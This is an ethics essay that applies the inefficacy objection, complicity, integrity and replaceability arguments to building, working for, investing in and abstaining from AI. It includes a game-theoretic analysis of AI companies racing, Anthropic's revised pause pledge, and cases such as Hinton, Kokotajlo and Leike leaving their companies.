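Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that we usually know enough to be close to this exception. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. For years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and he would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Kagan's method seems to imply that buying one shirt adds about one shirt to production. But your purchase is almost certain not to be the one that takes sales to 18,001.

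To put a number on it, suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance of selling exactly 18,001 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion. Passing that point would lead Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts, so the expected effect of one purchase is

5,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000006 shirts

Real sales can jump in ways a bell curve doesn't predict, but the answer would still be far below one shirt. Budolfson argues that waste and spare stock protect real producers from small changes in demand in much the same way.

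His objection probably applies to a single chatbot subscription. A company that plans its data centres around forecasts for many millions of customers won't cancel one because a single customer leaves. The objection less clearly applies to a campaign that persuades 100,000 people to leave. We know much less about the thresholds in a young industry that depends on the mood of its investors than about those in the example of Richard's T-shirts.

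### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, agrees that one person's act often makes no difference, but denies that it is therefore useless. Many people who vote in a large election think they are helping their candidate win, though they don't expect the result to depend on their vote. Nefsky thinks they are right, and that a person can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens.

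She doesn't count every causal contribution as help. In a 2017 paper, she proposed, roughly, that your act can help if the result might still not happen, partly because too few people act as you do. For example, joining a boycott of AI products can help while the boycott might fail for lack of members. If the boycott is already certain to succeed or fail, joining is superfluous.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism against Nefsky, replies that such cases are misdescribed, because either many of the acts make very small differences or a few trigger large ones. Kagan had argued something similar about a torture machine with a thousand switches, none of which seems to make the pain noticeably worse. If none did, a victim who felt no pain at the start would still say he felt none after the thousandth switch, so at least one must make a noticeable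 difference. This is a good argument about pain, but it doesn't answer Budolfson's objection that the chance of making a difference can be too small to matter.

Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* raises a further problem for the appeal to small chances. Ms Lavish drives a large car for fun most Sundays, often flies away for weekends and heats an indoor pool. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles almost everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's drives may produce exactly as much pollution as one of Lavish's and give her about as much pleasure. Either the expected harm is large enough to make both drives wrong, or it is so small that Lavish may take every one of hers, and neither conclusion seems right.

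Nefsky's solution is an imperfect obligation, a duty to refrain enough of the time rather than on every occasion. You can tell whether someone has met it only by looking at her choices over a long period. This would suit someone who worries about AI's total effect on jobs or energy use. She could have a duty to use AI sparingly without having to refuse a machine translation of a letter from a hospital.

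A duty to refrain often enough doesn't fit the case of George, a chemist who could take a job developing nerve gas. Nobody thinks he may do that work as long as he refrains often enough. His refusal also wouldn't bring the research any closer to stopping, because the laboratory has a replacement waiting. If he is right to refuse, the reason can't be that refusing would stop the research.

### Taking part in a wrong

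Taking part may matter because it can make a person complicit, meaning that they share responsibility for a wrong even if their part changes nothing. For example, a burglar's lookout shares responsibility for the burglary even if the gang had a spare lookout. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz argued that each airman was still accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part.

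Complicity is a better objection to building AI than to using it. An engineer who trains a company's most capable system is working towards the company's goal of superintelligence, while someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg is not. Budolfson also doubts that complicity explains what is wrong with buying from a bad company, because he thinks one purchase makes no difference to its revenue. This is harder to believe of a subscription, because the company receives the money, even if it is too little to affect any decision.

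People can also join a wrongful project to obstruct it. Oskar Schindler belonged to the Nazi party and ran factories that used forced labour, but he saved about 1,200 Jews, and his last factory produced hardly any usable ammunition. We admire him because he used his position against the people he was supposed to serve. George could offer a similar defence if he took the job and slowed the research down, but not if he worked as hard as the man he had replaced.

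Williams had a different objection to the view that George must take the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides it into two complaints. One is that utilitarianism holds us responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George refuses and his rival makes a better nerve gas, then under utilitarianism George is almost as responsible as if he had made it himself. The other is about integrity, which for Williams meant living by the commitments that make you who you are. George would have to give up one of his deepest commitments simply because of what somebody else plans to do. He could hardly be committed to something he had to give up whenever the calculation changed.

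Integrity can't be the whole answer, since a committed torturer may have it too. What a person is committed to also matters, and opposing chemical weapons is a decent thing to devote a life to.

In a 1979 article on symbolic protest, Thomas Hill argued that people can have good reason to dissociate themselves from wrongdoing even if they don't expect to stop it. Suppose your tennis club votes to exclude Black players. You may resign even though you know the rule will stay, because by remaining a member you would appear to accept it. Resigning ends your association with the wrong even if nobody follows you.

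The fighters in the Warsaw ghetto are harder to account for, because they used force. We usually justify self-defence by its chance of preventing harm, so hopeless resistance is a puzzle. Daniel Statman discussed this puzzle in a 2008 article and argued that people who resist hopelessly can still defend their honour. Their attackers treat them as if they didn't matter, and by fighting back they refuse to accept that treatment. On this view, the fighters succeeded at something even though they lost the battle.

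If the fighters improved the world by upholding their dignity, as a defender of the effectiveness test might say, then any sincere act of defiance could pass the test in the same way, including a completely futile protest against computers. The test could then no longer reject a campaign just because it would change nothing else. Statman's argument also concerns people under attack, which George isn't, so Hill's argument fits him better.

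### Clean hands at other people's expense

Glover thought such refusals could be self-indulgent. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had said that a brave person doesn't take part in lies, even if the lies go on to dominate the world. Glover replied that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong.

Another of Williams's examples shows this most clearly. A traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captured Indians. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If he refuses, the soldiers will kill them all. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious that Jim should accept, not that he must refuse. But if Jim refuses merely to avoid feeling like a killer, he lets nineteen more people die to spare his feelings.

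Williams replied that Jim's horror expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and isn't just an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other harms. In a 1976 essay, Williams also distinguished acting out of concern for other people from acting out of concern for one's own virtue. A generous woman helps her neighbour because he needs help. If she helps mainly to think of herself as generous, she is being self-indulgent. George may refuse because he is thinking about what nerve gas does to people, not about his own purity.

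Glover accepted part of this. If Jim said that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see an admirable trait that had too strong a hold on him. It would be different if he explained that an article by Bernard Williams had persuaded him to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives. But Glover thought that Jim would make the wrong decision in both cases, even though we could admire his character in the first.

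He also pointed out that strong moral feelings can be mistaken. An atheist with a strict religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning and be right to ignore the feeling.

The charge of self-indulgence is strongest when the refusal harms other people. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. If George refuses, he costs his family an income and perhaps speeds up the weapons' development. But an engineer with good prospects who turns down a job at an AI company may lose only some salary, and her replacement may be about as careful as she is, so it would be strange to call her self-indulgent.

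### The case for building it carefully

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google and warned about the technology's dangers. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Some AI companies have treated replaceability as a reason to take part. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He and Musk founded OpenAI with others later that year. Several of its researchers, worried about safety, left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

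Anthropic makes this argument in the document it published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants its AI, Claude, to have. The company calls its strategy a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it says, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". It also accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

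This resembles the argument for George taking the job, but George does good by being a less productive weapons researcher than his rival. A company that wants to influence the most advanced AI has to keep up with its competitors, so any benefit must come from elsewhere, such as safety research that others can use or showing that a cautious company can make money. Those benefits have to outweigh the extra competition. In 2023 Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude the previous spring but held off releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. It has since become one of the leading competitors.

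Suppose two companies each have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, and each believes it is the more careful one. The table gives invented figures for one company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 1% | 20% |
| We build | 10% | 15% |

If the rival is certain to build, joining in reduces the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. If the rival is certain to hold back, building raises it from 1 to 10 per cent. The right choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability that the rival will build. Building is safer if

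10(1 − *q*) + 15*q* < 1(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or *q* > 9/14

That is about 64 per cent. If both companies are surer than that, both build, and the risk is 15 per cent by their own estimates. If each had trusted the other to hold back, the risk would have been 1 per cent. Neither company wanted a race, but when each announces that AI is coming regardless, the other has more reason to believe it, and acting on that belief helps make it true. Each also thinks it is the more careful company, and they can't both be right.

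George knows that his rival wants the job anyway, and George's belief doesn't make that true. An AI company's situation is different because its own behavior is part of what its competitors are trying to predict.

A credible promise to stop could therefore be valuable, because it would give rivals a reason to expect restraint. Anthropic made such a promise in its 2023 safety policy, pledging to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe.

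According to the figures in the table, Anthropic is right if its rivals are certain to build. They may well build regardless of what Anthropic promises, since there are several of them in more than one country. But by dropping the pledge, Anthropic also signaled that they could no longer expect it to stop first. A pause that depends on having a comfortable lead gives little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks. Proposals to coordinate a slowdown, including the one Anthropic's chief executive made in September, are meant to give everyone a reason to expect restraint at the same time.

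The argument also sets no limit on the danger a company may create. If a rival's system had a 61 per cent chance of killing everyone and yours had a 60 per cent chance, the argument would count building yours first as an improvement. Most people would want to add that nobody may build such a system, however reckless the competition. An account based on complicity supports that rule, because someone who makes a wrong slightly less bad still takes part in it. Someone who judges only by results can reply that cutting the risk by one percentage point saves millions of lives on average. Because the argument sets no limit of its own, a company that uses it should support enforceable limits on everybody, including itself.

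### Leaving the companies

People who already have the job face the problem of replaceability when they consider resigning. A company will usually replace a researcher who leaves, though perhaps not immediately or with anyone as good. Any further effect of her resignation depends on what she does next and whether anyone notices that she left.

Glover wrote that someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a large influence by refusing to go along with everyone else. Hinton was in a similar position, and leaving Google let him talk about AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Most engineers can't expect newspapers to report their departure.

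A less famous employee can still have an effect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. The company kept building AI, but his refusal helped free other former employees to criticise it.

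Jan Leike, who had led some of OpenAI's safety research, left in the same year and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. Moving to a company he trusted more was sensible if what matters is how carefully companies build advanced AI, but it did not answer the objection that helping to build it at all is wrong.

Leaving can also harm other people. If the most worried employees go, nobody may be left to object when a manager wants to skip a safety test. But an employee can easily go on saying "I can do more good from the inside" for years, especially if her shares are rising in value. If she believes it, she could write down in advance what would make her leave and show it to a friend outside the company.

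A researcher who wants AI companies to stop may also feel it is unfair to keep her salary while colleagues give up theirs. Glover didn't think fairness always requires us to join in. If you stop pushing a car, the others have to push harder, but nobody finds it harder to vote because you stayed at home. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) answers that leaving the work to others can be unfair even if it doesn't add to their burden. The researcher may add to her colleagues' burden by staying, since a small group of people resigning has less influence than a large one, while each member risks as much.

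For investors, the effect of refusing to take part depends on how they invest. When someone sells shares in a large public company, another investor buys them and the company's funds stay the same. Refusing to put money into a new company can make more difference, particularly if it has few other backers. In both cases the investor avoids profiting from work she thinks is wrong, which may be reason enough not to invest.

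### Refusing to use AI

Users have much less influence than employees. In January 2026, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu argued in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that refusing to use AI doesn't protect society from it. They wrote that nobody can stop billions of smartphone owners from using a widely available technology that makes their lives easier or more entertaining. Communities that abstain would miss out on tools that privileged people already use, and would be easier to manipulate because they wouldn't understand AI. Moore and Ogbunu want people to learn how the technology works and to demand ownership and control of it.

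Abstaining from AI has been compared to abstinence-only sex education, which research has found to be ineffective or even counterproductive at preventing teenage pregnancy. The comparison is a good warning to campaigners. But abstinence does prevent pregnancy, and teaching it fails largely because teenagers don't do as they were told. Religious leaders who restrict AI have the same difficulty. A journalist who covers Orthodox Judaism told The Nation that it doesn't matter how strict a rabbi is if nobody follows his rules. This is a reason not to rely on abstention as a policy for everyone, but it doesn't show that any particular person is wrong to abstain.

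Some refusals also have more effect than Moore and Ogbunu's general argument suggests. Their opening example is Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, who promised that his company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he and a colleague were in charge. His decision affects what one large publisher buys, and therefore whether it pays human artists, without his having to persuade billions of people.

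An ordinary user's best reasons to abstain depend on what she thinks is wrong with AI. If she objects to its total effect on workers or the environment, Nefsky's imperfect obligation lets her use AI occasionally while supporting better rules. If she shares Rabbi Ruttenberg's objection to theft, using AI sparingly doesn't solve the problem, because she would still benefit from the theft. Budolfson's argument wouldn't reassure her either, since her objection doesn't depend on whether the thief benefits.

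People who abstain for that reason can still follow Moore and Ogbunu's advice about education. They can learn how a chatbot works from a book, or from a friend who uses one, and then ask their representative to regulate it. Many people who have never owned a gun know enough about guns to have a sensible opinion on gun laws.
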